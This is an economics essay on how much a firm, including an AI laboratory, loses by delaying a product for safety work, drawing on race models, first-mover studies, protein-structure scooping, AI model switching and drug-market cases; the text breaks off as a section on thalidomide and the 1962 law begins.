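The formula assumes that a firm loses only the prize if it has an accident. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study a race in which a disaster ends both firms' profits. But even an accident that harms only the winner can cost it more than the prize, because a faulty product may damage sales of everything else the company makes. If that further loss came to about 1.4 times the value of the prize, a three-month delay would break even when b is 2, and any larger loss would make the delay worthwhile. An established company with many products could lose that much, but a start-up with no other business has only the prize to lose, so it has more reason to take the risk.

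A rival's accident can also help a careful firm that came second. Suppose one hasty winner in five has an accident. In those cases, the runner-up may get the market if customers still want the product, but it gets nothing if the accident puts them off it altogether.

Experiments suggest that the risk of ruin alone does not make competitors careful. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two players each run a company for an unknown number of rounds. A safe choice costs money and moves the company forward one step, while an unsafe choice moves it one and a half steps. The company ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, but it alone faces the risk that its unsafe choices will cause a setback that wipes out everything it earned. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested people in a race with this kind of risk. They often chose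 the unsafe option at every level of risk, even when the maximum chance of a setback was 90%.

These choices may have been reasonable, because a player who is behind will probably miss the prize anyway and has little to lose by gambling. The participants, mostly from South Africa or Poland, also had no staff or customers to protect, as a real company would. Still, a firm planning a delay would be unwise to use a low value for b just because an accident would ruin its rivals.

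## When a rival can overtake a leader that slows down

The single-prize formula ignores a firm's lead, which usually offers some protection during a pause. The lead protects the firm less if a rival can leapfrog, meaning go from behind to in front without closing the gap step by step. If the rival cannot get past, even a tiny lead may be enough for preemption, in which a firm moves early and its rival gives up.

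### Why a tiny head start can end a race

Fudenberg and colleagues showed that a head start of a single day can make a rival give up. In their first model, a firm's discovery rate rises with the total time it has spent on research. Two firms work equally hard, so the one that started first always has the higher rate, though its rival may get lucky and make the discovery first. The prize is large enough to cover the research costs of one firm but not two, and a firm that stops cannot come back.

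Suppose the prize is worth $100 million, research costs each firm $40 million a year, and a firm working alone would need two years on average. Without discounting, that firm would spend an average of $80 million and make a $20 million profit. If two firms started together, one of them would succeed after 17 months on average. Each would spend about $57 million for an even chance of the prize, and so lose about $7 million on average.

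One of the two firms ought to quit, and the head start determines which. An inexperienced firm seldom discovers anything, so the early months of research bring in little to offset their cost. With these figures, two level firms that had each worked for about nine weeks could expect to break even from then on, because the least productive period would be behind them. The firm that started a day earlier reaches this point first and never quits after that. The rival, still just short of it, would lose money by staying, so it would drop out. Both firms can foresee this, so the rival never starts, since it would be paying for nine weeks of research with only a small chance of an early discovery.

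The model does not allow pauses, because a firm that stops is out for good. If pauses were possible, the leader could stop for any time shorter than its head start and still be ahead when it resumed, so the rival would have no more reason to join than before. A longer pause would make the rival the favourite, and by the same reasoning the former leader would then quit. A firm with a one-day lead would therefore win the whole market if it kept working, but lose it if it paused for two days of extra testing. However, a rival that never starts gains no experience, so each month the leader works lengthens the pause it could take without losing its lead.

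### How stages and hidden progress keep rivals in

Competition returns when the research has two stages. A firm must make a preliminary invention before it can begin work on the final design, and a firm that is behind in the first stage may still complete it first. That firm then becomes more likely to win than the former leader, sometimes by enough to make the former leader quit. Fudenberg and colleagues found that, depending on costs and rewards, the follower may drop out at once, try for a limited time or carry on to the end. The follower gains most by finishing the first stage early, because after a certain date the other firm has too much experience to be driven out, and the follower would have to compete with it in the second stage as well.

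Hidden progress has a similar effect. In the third model there is no luck, and the first firm to complete a fixed number of steps wins. In each period a firm can take one step, or two at more than twice the cost, and it learns its rival's choice only after the period ends. Suppose the prize is $100 million, one step costs $10 million and two cost $25 million. The leader needs one more step and its rival needs two. If the leader were sure to take one step, the rival could take two, draw level and have an even chance of the prize. If the leader were sure to take two, the rival would quit, and the leader would have spent $15 million more than it needed to. Each firm therefore has to choose at random. The leader takes two steps half the time, while the rival quits 70% of the time and takes two steps the other 30%.

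A rival two or more steps behind cannot catch up before the leader notices, so the rival drops out and the leader continues at the slower, cheaper pace. Halving the delay before firms see each other's work halves the gap from which a rival can compete. With no delay, any lead would end the race. A leader that cannot see its rival's current work therefore hurries half the time, even though it would go slowly if it could see that work.

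### What a six-month pause does to the leader's chance

A simple staged race shows how much a lead helps a firm that pauses. Each firm completes stages at a rate of one a year. The leader needs one more stage but stops for six months while its rival continues, then resumes at the same rate as the rival.

| Rival's position when the pause begins | Leader's chance of winning without the pause | Leader's chance with the pause | Share of its chance lost |
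|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 50% | 30% | 39% |
| One stage behind | 75% | 61% | 19% |
| Two stages behind | 87.5% | 80% | 9% |

When the rival starts one stage behind, it has a 61% chance of completing nothing during the pause, which leaves the leader with a 75% chance of winning. The rival has a 30% chance of completing one stage, which leaves the leader with a 50% chance, and a 9% chance of completing both remaining stages and winning. Overall, the leader's chance of winning is 61%.

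Without discounting, the single-prize formula gives the same 39% loss when the firms are level. When the rival is two stages behind and needs three years on average to finish, the formula overstates the loss, giving 15% instead of 9%. The timing of the loss also differs. When the firms are level, the leader's chance of winning falls by 11 percentage points in the first three months of the pause and by 9 in the next three. When the rival is two stages behind, it falls by 3.5 points in the first three months and by 4.4 in the next three.

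A leader that can see its rival can also cut the pause short. If the rival is one stage behind and the leader restarts as soon as the rival draws level, the leader's chance of winning falls only to 65%. A deadline makes the same pause more harmful. *Chasing Contests* (2024) models a race much like this one, with a leader one breakthrough ahead and equal rates, but nobody wins if time runs out. With a deadline one year away, a six-month pause would cut the leader's chance from 58% to 33%, mainly because the leader might not finish in time.

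### Who works hardest

Assuming that both firms advance at equal rates is a simplification, because their effort depends on their positions in the race. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader makes more effort than the follower, and that efforts rise as the gap between them narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, got a similar result for a two-stage race. If the follower catches up, both firms work harder, because the former leader has more to lose and the former follower has more to win. In most of their simulations, the firm that pulled ahead sped up and the one that fell behind slowed down or quit.

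The leader may even be able to ignore its rival. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) studied a race without luck and found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it were alone. If competition affects the winner at all, it does so only in the first stage. Which firm wins depends on factors such as how much each values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress.

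If followers do slow down, the example overstates how much a pause hurts the leader. Suppose a rival one stage behind works at half speed until it catches up. The pause then lowers the leader's chance of winning from 83% to 74%, a loss of 12% instead of 19%. But if the pause prompts the rival to work at full speed for those six months, the leader's chance falls to 66%. It is hard to say which is more likely. In Grossman and Shapiro's model, a firm does best to spend less when its rival spends less, so the follower might slow down too. But a follower that was about to quit might stay in because the pause gives it a chance to catch up.

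Laboratory experiments support only part of this theory. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) found that players made the most effort on average when they were tied. *Racing with uncertainty*, an earlier test of the 1987 model, found that leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind, and that the race did not come to resemble a monopoly as the gap widened. A company that is ahead therefore can't rely on its rival to reduce its effort.

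### The rush to launch first

These races end with a discovery. In other cases, a firm often already has a product it could sell and must decide when to launch it. Waiting may make the product better or cheaper to produce, but a rival may launch in the meantime.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) showed in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* that fear of coming second can push firms to launch so early that the leader earns no more than the follower. Suppose the follower always earns $18 million, while the leader earns the most, $30 million, by launching in month 24. Each month earlier costs the leader $1 million because the technology is still expensive. If one firm plans to launch in month 24, the other can launch in month 23 and earn $29 million instead of $18 million. The first firm then prefers month 22, and so on back to month 12, when the leader also earns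 only $18 million.

A cautious firm that lets its rival go first in month 12 loses market share for a time but no profit, because the rush to be first has already eliminated the extra profit from leading. If the cautious firm could convincingly promise to go second, its rival could wait until month 24 and earn $30 million. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) points out that each firm may be worse off in the rush than if one of them could make such a promise.

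Fudenberg and Tirole found that the result does not hold in general for more than two firms, and that both firms may launch late together if there is little to gain from going first. In a 1992 model by Hendricks, which Hoppe describes, firms also rush less when they are unsure whether a rival can innovate. Some evidence suggests that real firms do rush. Genesove studied US daily newspapers deciding whether to buy offset presses in the 1960s. In towns where one of two newspapers had closed, the survivor was less likely to buy an offset press, as one would expect if competition had been hurrying it.

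### When the later entrant does better

A firm can also earn more by launching second. *Better Late than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993) models two firms that each choose one date to launch a technology whose quality improves steadily. The first to launch has the market to itself for a while, and the other keeps developing and then launches a better product. In some conditions this leads to the usual rush to launch first, but in others the first firm launches at the date that suits it best, and the second waits and earns more over the life of the product. The first firm would rather be second, but it can't be if its rival refuses to launch first.

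Waiting is more profitable when buyers differ in how much they value quality, because the two products then appeal to different people and the firms do not have to cut prices as far. It is less profitable if early buyers are locked in or the follower learns slowly from the first product. The model also implies that a challenger can pass up its own best chance to go first and leave an established company to lead. The challenger knows that a company with an older product to protect would choose a later launch date if it had to go first.

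Later work made this advantage look less common. Hoppe reports that Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube reworked the main example and found that firms always race to be first if quality improves at no cost, because the temporary monopoly is then worth more than having the better product. Coming second pays only when the research needed to improve the product is expensive. In the more general *Innovation timing games* (2005), Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube found the same for new products, but for new production processes they found a second-mover advantage whatever the research cost. These models may therefore not favour a firm that plans to come second with a safer product, especially if its rival needs only time to match that safety.

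A later entrant can also learn from the first. In a model that Hoppe published in 2000, neither firm knows whether a new technology is good until one adopts it and the other sees the result. Suppose a launch costs $40 million. If the product is good, the first firm earns $100 million and the second earns $70 million, both before the launch cost. If it is bad, the first firm loses its $40 million and the second never launches. With a 90% chance that the product is good, going first is worth $50 million on average and going second $27 million. At 50%, going first is worth $10 million and going second $15 million. Going second is worth more when the chance is below about 57%.

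Hoppe found that a lower chance of success can leave both firms better off. When it falls just below the point at which waiting becomes attractive, the firms stop rushing to adopt first and their expected profits jump. But if every firm waits for another to go first, the technology may take a very long time to arrive. In a model by Mariotti that Hoppe describes, there is some chance that no firm ever adopts it.

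The same reasoning applies to safety if the first product's accidents happen soon and in public, because the second firm can then correct the fault before it launches. If the harm takes ten years to appear, or the first firm hides it, the second firm learns little about safety by coming second.

### How long to let a product mature

Bobtcheff and colleagues model two researchers who each have a breakthrough at a random time and keep it secret. A breakthrough becomes more valuable the longer it is developed, up to a point, but only the first researcher to publish gets any reward. Charles Darwin faced the same choice between developing his work further and publishing it. He wanted to write a full account of evolution but published a short version in 1858 after Alfred Russel Wallace sent him a paper with the same idea.

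Each keeps working as long as another month adds more to the value, in percentage terms, than the chance of being beaten in that month. If L(m) is the present value of publishing m years after the breakthrough, L′(m) is the rate at which it grows and λ is the constant rate at which the rival has breakthroughs, both publish when

L′(m) / L(m) = λ.

Suppose, for example, that a product released after m years of further work has a fraction 1 − exp(−2m) of its full value, so it reaches half its full value after about four months. Suppose also that the discount rate is 10% a year.

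| Rival's breakthrough rate per year | Time spent on further work | Share of full value reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no rival) | 18 months | 95% |
| 0.5 | 9 months | 77% |
| 2 | 4 months | 49% |

Both firms release a much poorer product when they expect each other to be quick. If safety is part of what improves with time, the product is also less safe. Bobtcheff and colleagues also found that general progress can either speed up or delay publication. Researchers publish sooner if they all become better at making discoveries, because they have more to fear from each other, but they wait longer if each month of development adds proportionally more value.

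When two researchers compete and one makes discoveries faster, the faster one lets ideas mature for longer because it has less to fear from its rival. This suggests that in a technology race, the strongest developer risks the least by being careful. But widening the gap makes the slower researcher publish even sooner, and in some circumstances this makes the faster one publish sooner too.

Hill and Stein's study of rushed protein structures tested a version of this model. Structures with high scientific potential were 60% more likely to be raced for than those with low potential. Scientists finished them more than two months sooner, at a quality about 0.7 standard deviations lower. In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein also randomly varied how much competition scientists expected. Those who expected more said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. This is further evidence that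 competition itself causes the haste, though survey answers may differ from behaviour in a laboratory.

### What to establish about a real race

An estimate of how much a particular leader would lose by pausing should start with the number of stages each firm still has to complete. Time already spent is a poor substitute, since a rival that started two years later may have got through the hardest stage quickly by luck. A stage counts towards a lead only if the rival has to complete it too, so the leader is less far ahead than it seems if the rival can buy or license the result.

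Whether a rival can overtake a leader that slows down also depends on how much the firms can see of each other's progress. When one firm is clearly in front, openness helps it, because rivals may give up and the leader can end a pause if one of them gets close. When firms are level, openness can make them less willing to wait. In the maturation model, secrecy gives researchers some time to develop their ideas, but if both knew that they had made the breakthrough at the same moment, neither would wait at all. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, found that when an accident would end every firm's profits, firms may race on indefinitely if they are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. Even a visible pause can mislead rivals, because it may not be a safety measure. Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026), in *Racing with a rearview mirror*, show that investors in a race may take breaks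 simply because results arrive late.

Whether a leader should pause its research or only its release depends on how easily rivals can copy its product. In the model in *Research Races* (Llambias and Murphy, 2026), an innovation needs two breakthroughs, and a firm may release the first one on its own. An early release brings in money sooner and stops the rival from claiming that breakthrough, but it also lets a rival that was behind start on the second. A leader that holds back an unfinished product for testing therefore gives up some early income but keeps its rival from catching up by copying. If it continues its research during the tests, it may lose none of its lead. The model also implies that firms release incomplete work more often when releasing it costs less. Llambias and Murphy use this to explain why online news outlets publish sooner and check fewer facts than printed newspapers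 did.

A late but better product can still win customers who are free to switch at the end of the month. But if customers have signed ten-year contracts or built their own systems around the first product, a firm that arrives three months late may wait a decade for another chance.

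## What arriving first has been worth in real markets

A ten-year contract is only one way a short lead can become a lasting one. Since the 1970s, economists and marketing researchers have tried to measure how much pioneers, the first firms to sell in a new market, gain from being first. Early studies found large, durable gains, partly because they counted the wrong firms.

Montgomery and Lieberman's *First Movers Advantages* (1988) surveyed this research and popularized the term "first-mover advantage". It focused on three possible causes, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. A pioneer may hold a technological lead, for instance because it has had longer to learn to make the product cheaply. It may take scarce assets, such as the best sites or distribution channels, before rivals arrive. Or it may keep its customers,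 because they trust a product they have tried or because switching would take time and money. Latecomers also have advantages, since they can copy what the pioneer paid to develop, wait until it is clear what customers want, and enter with a newer technology that the pioneer is slow to adopt.

A few months of safety work would put some of a pioneer's advantages at more risk than others. A late firm can often make up three months of manufacturing experience, but it may never win back a supplier that signed an exclusive contract with a rival in the meantime. Switching costs matter only for customers who choose a product during the delay, and they may be a handful or most of the market.

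### How failed pioneers went missing

Most of the early studies used a database called PIMS, in which each business reported whether it was one of the pioneers in its market, an early follower or a late entrant. In consumer goods, pioneers had an average market share of 29%, early followers 17% and late entrants 12%. A study of another database estimated that the second brand in a market would get a share 71% as large as the pioneer's, and the third a share 58% as large. The magazine Advertising Age reported that of 25 brands that led their markets in 1923, 19 still led in 1983.

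The databases left out failed businesses and, as Golder and Tellis pointed out in *Pioneer Advantage*, relied on one person's account of events that might be decades old. In PIMS, several firms in the same market could call themselves pioneers, and 52% of all firms in the database did.

Golder and Tellis instead looked for the first firm to make a sale, using 450 articles and 125 books written as close to the events as possible. They calculated results for 36 markets. They counted a pioneer as a failure if it had stopped selling under its original brand name.

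| | Earlier studies | Golder and Tellis |
|---|---|---|
| Pioneers that failed | None, or not counted | 47% |
| Average share of surviving pioneers | About 30% | 19% |
| Average share of all pioneers | Not measured | 10% |
| Pioneers that still led their market | Almost half | 11% |

Of the 36 pioneers, 19 survived, with an average market share of 19%. Counting the other 17 as zero brings the average for all 36 down to about 10%. Leaving out the failures explains nine of the 20 percentage points between the old estimate and the new one. Golder and Tellis think the rest probably comes from how the earlier studies identified pioneers. One had treated Miller Lite as the first light beer, although Trommer's Red Letter went on sale 14 years before it. 3M sold a copier nine years before Xerox, which many people believe was first. Firms that dominate a market tend to get the credit for starting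 it, so surveys can record successful followers as pioneers.

The study is weaker evidence that following is better than pioneering. It compares pioneers with "early leaders", the firms that had the largest market share when the market began to grow. Early leaders had an average share of 28%, and only 8% of them failed. But a firm had to succeed to become an early leader, so the comparison leaves out followers that failed before that point, just as the old studies left out failed pioneers.

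Early leaders also entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, or five years in markets that began after the Second World War. Safety work rarely takes that long, so these figures can't show how much market position a company would lose by delaying a few months. They do suggest that even a head start of several years often doesn't last. In the post-war markets, the median pioneer led for only five years.

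### Profit and the pace of change

Measuring success by market share favors pioneers, because the first firm in a market starts with all of it. VanderWerf and Mahon found in 1997 that studies were far more likely to report an advantage to going first if they used this measure. When they excluded it and several other questionable methods, they found no advantage, according to UCLA Anderson Review. *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage?* found that going first lowered long-term profit on average.

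A company that delays a finished product three months for safety tests should not expect to gain from coming second as other followers do. Followers save money partly by copying what the pioneer paid to develop. This company has already paid most of those costs, so it could lose some of the customers it would have won by launching first without saving much. Long-term averages can also hide good early years. Golder and Tellis note that every pioneer has the market to itself for a time, and that some pioneers that failed may have earned a good return first.

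Firms that go first also differ from those that follow, so it is hard to tell how much of the pioneers' success comes from timing. In the consumer-goods data behind the 29% figure, their advantage disappeared once researchers controlled for product quality, price, advertising and the number of competitors. But those controls may remove part of the real effect of timing, since a firm may have few competitors because it went first.

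Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla argued in 2005 that the value of going first depends on how quickly the market and its technology change. In their models, pioneers had a better chance when the market developed slowly and no important technical advance came along. A 2016 study of European mobile phone companies supports the point about technology. The pioneers of second-generation (2G) networks had higher market shares and profits, but lost both advantages when 3G arrived.

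*Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* found a similar pattern in 36 types of product. Where later entrants benefited most from newer technology, pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often. Pioneers also did worse where buyers cared more about quality, and better where they cared more about variety. A late but safer product should therefore do best where the technology is still improving and buyers treat safety as part of quality.

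Lieberman now says that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", though he thinks small start-ups have little choice but to pioneer a market or a niche. He advises the largest companies in an industry to follow quickly instead, because they have the money to enter a market after someone else has paid to create it.

### A cleaner test from science

Pioneers and followers in a market usually sell different products and enter years apart. But in the structural biology races Hill and Stein studied, both teams solved the structure of the same or a very similar protein at nearly the same time.

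Journals require biologists to upload a protein structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before they publish it. The archive keeps the structure secret until publication, usually for two to six months. Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which a team had already uploaded its structure when a rival's became public. The losing team had finished its work, so it would probably have been first if the rival had not existed. The archive also releases structures that never appear in a journal, so the data include teams that gave up on publishing after they uploaded.

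In one race, a team at the University of California, Irvine uploaded its structure a week before a team at Leiden University, and the archive released it two months before Leiden's. The Irvine paper appeared in Science and received 52 citations in five years, while the Leiden paper appeared in a less prominent journal and received 39.

Losing papers received 21% fewer citations on average, which still left them with 44% of the pair's total. Most of the gap arose because losers were about 20% less likely to publish in a top-ten journal, and it shrank to 4% when Hill and Stein controlled for the journal. Teams from the top 50 universities won slightly more often than others, but adjusting for differences between the teams barely changed the results.

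Scientists on losing teams also received 20% fewer citations to the papers they published over the next five years. The reduction was 34% for scientists early in their careers and 16% for veterans. Reputation also affected how citations were split. A well-known team that beat a little-known one received 65% of the citations to the two papers, while a little-known team that beat a well-known one received only 46%. If customers behave like scientists, an established company loses less by coming second than a newcomer does.

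Scientists greatly overestimate what they stand to lose by being scooped. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who expected a scooped paper to receive 59% fewer citations. They also estimated a 27% chance that a rival would scoop them between submission and publication, when the actual chance was about 3%.

A firm that made the same mistake about the cost of coming second could wrongly skip safety work. Suppose again that a firm and its only rival each need six months on average, and that three months of safety work would cut the chance of an accident from 20% to 5%. If coming second costs 21% of the prize, a careful firm keeps about 90% of the value of the race, compared with 80% for a hasty one. But if the firm believes that coming second costs 59%, it will expect to keep only 78% by being careful, so it will skip the work.

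In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein judged how promising each protein structure was by predicting its citations from what scientists knew about the protein beforehand. Scientists did quicker and poorer work on the most promising structures. Competition may explain this, but those proteins might just have been harder to work on.

To separate the effects of competition from those of difficulty, Hill and Stein looked at structural-genomics groups. These publicly funded teams aim to map a wide range of proteins and publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals. They spent longer on promising proteins, and the quality of their work fell less. The difference between them and other scientists suggests that competition shortens work on a promising structure by more than four months and lowers its quality by 0.4 standard deviations. These are probably low estimates, because these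 groups may also feel some competition.

In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein asked structural biologists how long they would take to finish a project. Those who read that they probably had no rival expected to take 17 months, while those who read that they probably had one expected to take 11. The second group's scores for planned quality checks were only 3.4% lower, though the gap was larger for the most substantial checks, such as repeating the main experiment. Scientists in other fields, from ecology to social psychology, also said they would work faster if they had a rival.

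The haste caused expensive rework. About 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories were too coarse for drug design, by one published standard. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality but usually had to run a new experiment. Replicating a typical structure costs about $120,000.

### Choosing a comparison

A company that uses past cases to estimate how much a delay would hurt it should choose markets where customers were about as free to leave as its own are. Customers are least free to leave where network effects are strong, meaning that a product becomes more useful as more people use it. Even a fast follower struggles to win users from a popular social network, so a short delay can hurt a company badly if it lets a rival build a large following. Going first is also riskier in these markets, because it is hard to predict what users will want and hard to change the product afterwards.

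Patents can protect a one-day lead for years, but only if rivals cannot find another way to make a similar product. In drugs, for example, several companies often sell different compounds for the same disease.

The share of sales lost to a delay also depends on how long the product would have been on the market. Suppose a product sells at a steady rate until a successor replaces it on a fixed date. A three-month delay loses 25% of its sales if it would have sold for a year, but less than 2% if it would have sold for 15 years. However, the company with the one-year product can compete again with a new product a year later.

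Switching costs determine how much of the careful firm's early loss lasts. Suppose a rival launches three months before a careful firm, and 10 of every 100 customers buy during that time. The two firms later get equal shares of the customers who are free to choose. If eight of the early buyers can never switch, the careful firm ends up with 46 customers instead of 50. If only one can never switch, it gets 49.5 on average.

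### Switching between AI models

Of 170 active AI chatbot users surveyed in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82% used at least two models and 53% used at least three. The respondents were unusually keen on technology, and some may only have been trying out a second model. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) separates trial from reliance by measuring which tasks people send to more than one assistant. ChatGPT's early start is still visible in the *Beyond Benchmarks* survey, where only 9% of ChatGPT users had switched to it from another model, compared with 31% of Claude users.

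Software developers also adopt new models quickly. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models, and found that use of a new model rose fast and levelled off within weeks. Some models took customers from rivals, while others mainly attracted new ones. A model released late may therefore still be adopted quickly if it is good enough. *State of AI* (2026), which examined 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on the same marketplace, found that no single model dominated. But OpenRouter's customers probably find switching easier than most, because they chose a service that offers many models.

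In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) added data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service and found frequent turnover among the leading models. More firms were using several models than before, but most still mainly used one. Firms seem to experiment and then settle on a model, so a late model has to be good enough to make them experiment again.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) treats the large user bases of US laboratories as a first-mover advantage that switching costs protect. People who change providers cannot easily take their chat history with them, and companies have to set up their coding tools, permissions and connections to other software again. The paper cites an estimate that moving more work to open models would be worth about $25 billion a year, and concludes that customers are paying extra for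 reliability, integration and not having to switch. Because the figure combines all three, it overstates what customers would pay just to avoid switching.

*Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) measured one of these costs. AI providers keep a processed copy of a long conversation, called a cache, so they can charge less for the next message. When researchers moved a conversation of 100,000 tokens from a DeepSeek model to a Qwen model, the first message cost about 25 times as much as it would have with the old provider's cache. But the new provider then had its own cache, so the customer pays this extra charge only once per conversation. Without a cache, the new provider was also 44% cheaper than the old one.

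AI may make it easier for customers to switch providers. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI agents will be able to handle the whole move, including converting data and testing connections. The only things still tying customers to a provider would then be history they could not export and business partners who refused to move with them.

A cautious laboratory also earns less goodwill where switching remains difficult. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) presents a model in which customers who cannot easily leave put less pressure on AI companies to reduce risks. If a laboratory arrives late with a safer AI model, many customers who would prefer it may already be tied to a rival.

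## Evidence from pharmaceuticals

Races between drug companies are better documented than races in most industries, because the FDA dates every approval and data firms count prescriptions month by month. Drug companies also have less control over when they enter a market than firms in other industries. Berndt, Bui and colleagues (1996) point out in *The Roles of Marketing, Product Quality, and Price Competition* that a company cannot enter until its laboratory finds a suitable molecule and the FDA approves it. This limited control makes it somewhat easier to separate the effect of entering early from the effect of being a strong company.

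### What a head start is worth

McKinsey's *Pharma's first-to-market advantage* covered 492 drug launches between 1986 and 2012 in 131 classes, or groups of drugs that work in the same way. Ten years after the first launch in a class, the first entrant's market share was six percentage points higher on average, but first entrants led fewer than half of the classes. A head start of three years or more gave a fairly large advantage, while one of a year or less was "meaningless". Large first entrants gained more than ten points, while smaller ones ended up with less than an equal share.

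These figures suggest that a few months of extra testing rarely changes a drug's market share a decade later, though the company still loses the sales it would have made in those months. McKinsey counted only drugs with sales of more than $100 million a year, so its sample, like those in the early studies of pioneers, leaves out commercial failures.

Other consultants put more weight on timing. Schulze and Ringel, in *What Matters Most in Biopharma Commercial Success?*, report that the best drug in a class used to do as well as the first, but this is less true now. Their 2013 study covered 53 drugs in 15 classes, according to Reuters Events' *Which Is More Important for Commercial Success*. A clinically better drug that came second lost about 12% of its achievable value. Strong drugs that launched two to five years after the first achieved only 38% of that value, and those more than five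 years behind achieved about 17%. Each figure rests on only a few drugs, because the study divided its sample by both timing and quality. But L.E.K. Consulting also found that fast followers sold nearly three times as much on average as late followers.

The followers in these studies are a better guide to how much market position a company loses by delaying for safety than the followers in older research, who often entered a decade after the pioneer. *Timelines of translational science* reports that most follow-on drugs in recent years were in human trials at the same time as the first drug in their class. Among drugs approved between 2010 and 2014, those that were first in their class spent an average of 9.8 years in trials, and follow-on drugs spent 8.9 years. A company that reaches the market a year after the first has therefore usually been developing its drug at the same time.

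### Zantac and Lipitor

SmithKline launched Tagamet, the first of a new class of ulcer drugs, in the United States in August 1977. Glaxo launched Zantac there almost six years later, at a 56% higher price. Zantac still overtook Tagamet in January 1988, and by May 1993 it had 55% of the drugstore market, compared with Tagamet's 21%.

Glaxo's sales force told doctors that patients needed to take Zantac only twice a day, not four times as with the original Tagamet, and that Zantac had fewer side effects. By June 1983, the FDA had recorded ten harmful interactions between Tagamet and other drugs. It did not record one for Zantac until 1992. Berndt and colleagues conclude that costly marketing overcame the pioneer's advantage, especially when it drew on this apparent difference in safety.

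The difference in safety between Zantac and Tagamet may have been smaller than doctors believed. Tagamet had been on the market longer, so there had been more time for its problems to come to light. Pink Sheet reported that the FDA objected in the mid-1980s when Glaxo told officials in Hawaii and California that Zantac was superior, because the agency knew of no adequate data showing this. Glaxo clearly gained a lot from a reputation for safety, but that is not quite the same as being rewarded for safety work.

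In *Late Mover Advantage*, Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi (1998) studied 13 brands in two classes of prescription drug. They had to withhold the names, but one class was probably ulcer drugs, because the entry dates match. In each class, the second entrant, which doctors rated as more innovative, overtook the pioneer.

| Prescriptions in the last month studied | First class | Second class |
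|---|---|---|
| Pioneer | 988,000 | 832,000 |
| Innovative second entrant | 1,722,000 | 1,539,000 |
| Other late entrants, on average | 227,000 | 268,000 |

The innovative entrants also slowed the pioneers' growth and made the pioneers' marketing less effective, while the other latecomers did neither. Heavier spending cannot explain both cases, since the second entrant spent more per month than the pioneer in one class and less in the other. The innovation ratings came from a survey of 32 doctors who already knew which drugs had succeeded, which may have influenced their answers. The doctors rated four qualities, and side effects were only one of them, along with dosage, effectiveness and range of uses.

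Lipitor is an even more striking latecomer. Merck launched the first statin, a type of drug that lowers cholesterol, in 1987. Warner-Lambert's Lipitor, the fifth, went on sale ten years later and became the top-selling statin barely three years after that, according to 6abc's *Against odds, Lipitor became world's top seller* (2011). Its lowest dose worked as well as its rivals' highest doses, which helped reassure doctors worried about safety. It also cost less than its rivals, and Pfizer, the industry's strongest marketer, helped sell it.

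Zantac and Lipitor were late because their companies started late, not because of safety work, so neither case passes the first check. The two cases do show that doctors will abandon a drug they have prescribed for years if they think a newer one is better, so a company that loses time to testing still has a chance to win them over. That chance depends on whether the testing produces a difference doctors can see. A similar drug with more safety data might do no better than the other late entrants in the table.

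### Obesity drugs

Novo Nordisk, the pioneer in the obesity drug race, has so far been losing to Eli Lilly. Novo launched its Wegovy injection in the United States in 2021, more than two years before Lilly's Zepbound. In the third quarter of 2026, Lilly's revenue rose 39% to $24.4 billion, according to Eli Lilly's *Lilly reports third-quarter 2026 financial results, raises full-year guidance* (2026). Zepbound, the diabetes drug Mounjaro and the new pill Foundayo brought in about $16.2 billion of that. Novo's total sales were about $11.9 billion, according to AktienCheck's *Eli Lilly gegen Novo Nordisk* (2026).

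Lilly had the stronger product. In a trial published in 2025 that compared the two injections directly, patients lost about 20% of their weight on Lilly's drug and 14% on Novo's. Novo also could not make enough of its drug to meet demand during its head start.

Novo is ahead of Lilly in weight-loss pills. It launched its Wegovy pill in January 2026, about three months before the FDA approved Lilly's Foundayo in April. The Wegovy pill brought in about $811 million in the third quarter, more than four times Foundayo's $184 million (Jensen, 2026, *Novo gets much-needed lift as Wegovy pill tops Wall Street forecasts*). The head start may explain part of this gap, but Novo also had a brand name that patients already knew. A few quarters are also too short a period to judge by, and the Wegovy pill had missed forecasts just a quarter earlier (Jensen, 2026, *Lilly climbs, Novo falls as obesity drug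 battle intensifies*).

We can learn little about caution from the injections and pills, because there is no sign that extra safety work by either company decided who came first. Pfizer's experience is more relevant. In April 2025 it gave up its own obesity pill, danuglipron, after a trial participant showed signs of liver injury, possibly caused by the drug. Later that year it bought Metsera, a small developer of obesity drugs, for up to about $10 billion. Pfizer probably did lose position by being cautious, since it had to pay a great deal to get back into the race. But danuglipron might have failed commercially anyway. Pfizer had already dropped a twice-daily version because so many patients stopped taking it. The $10 billion also does not measure what Pfizer lost by stopping, because it bought drugs that the company could hope to sell.

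### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

Each company in these races made its own safety decisions, but since 1962 US law has set most of the timetable for all of them.

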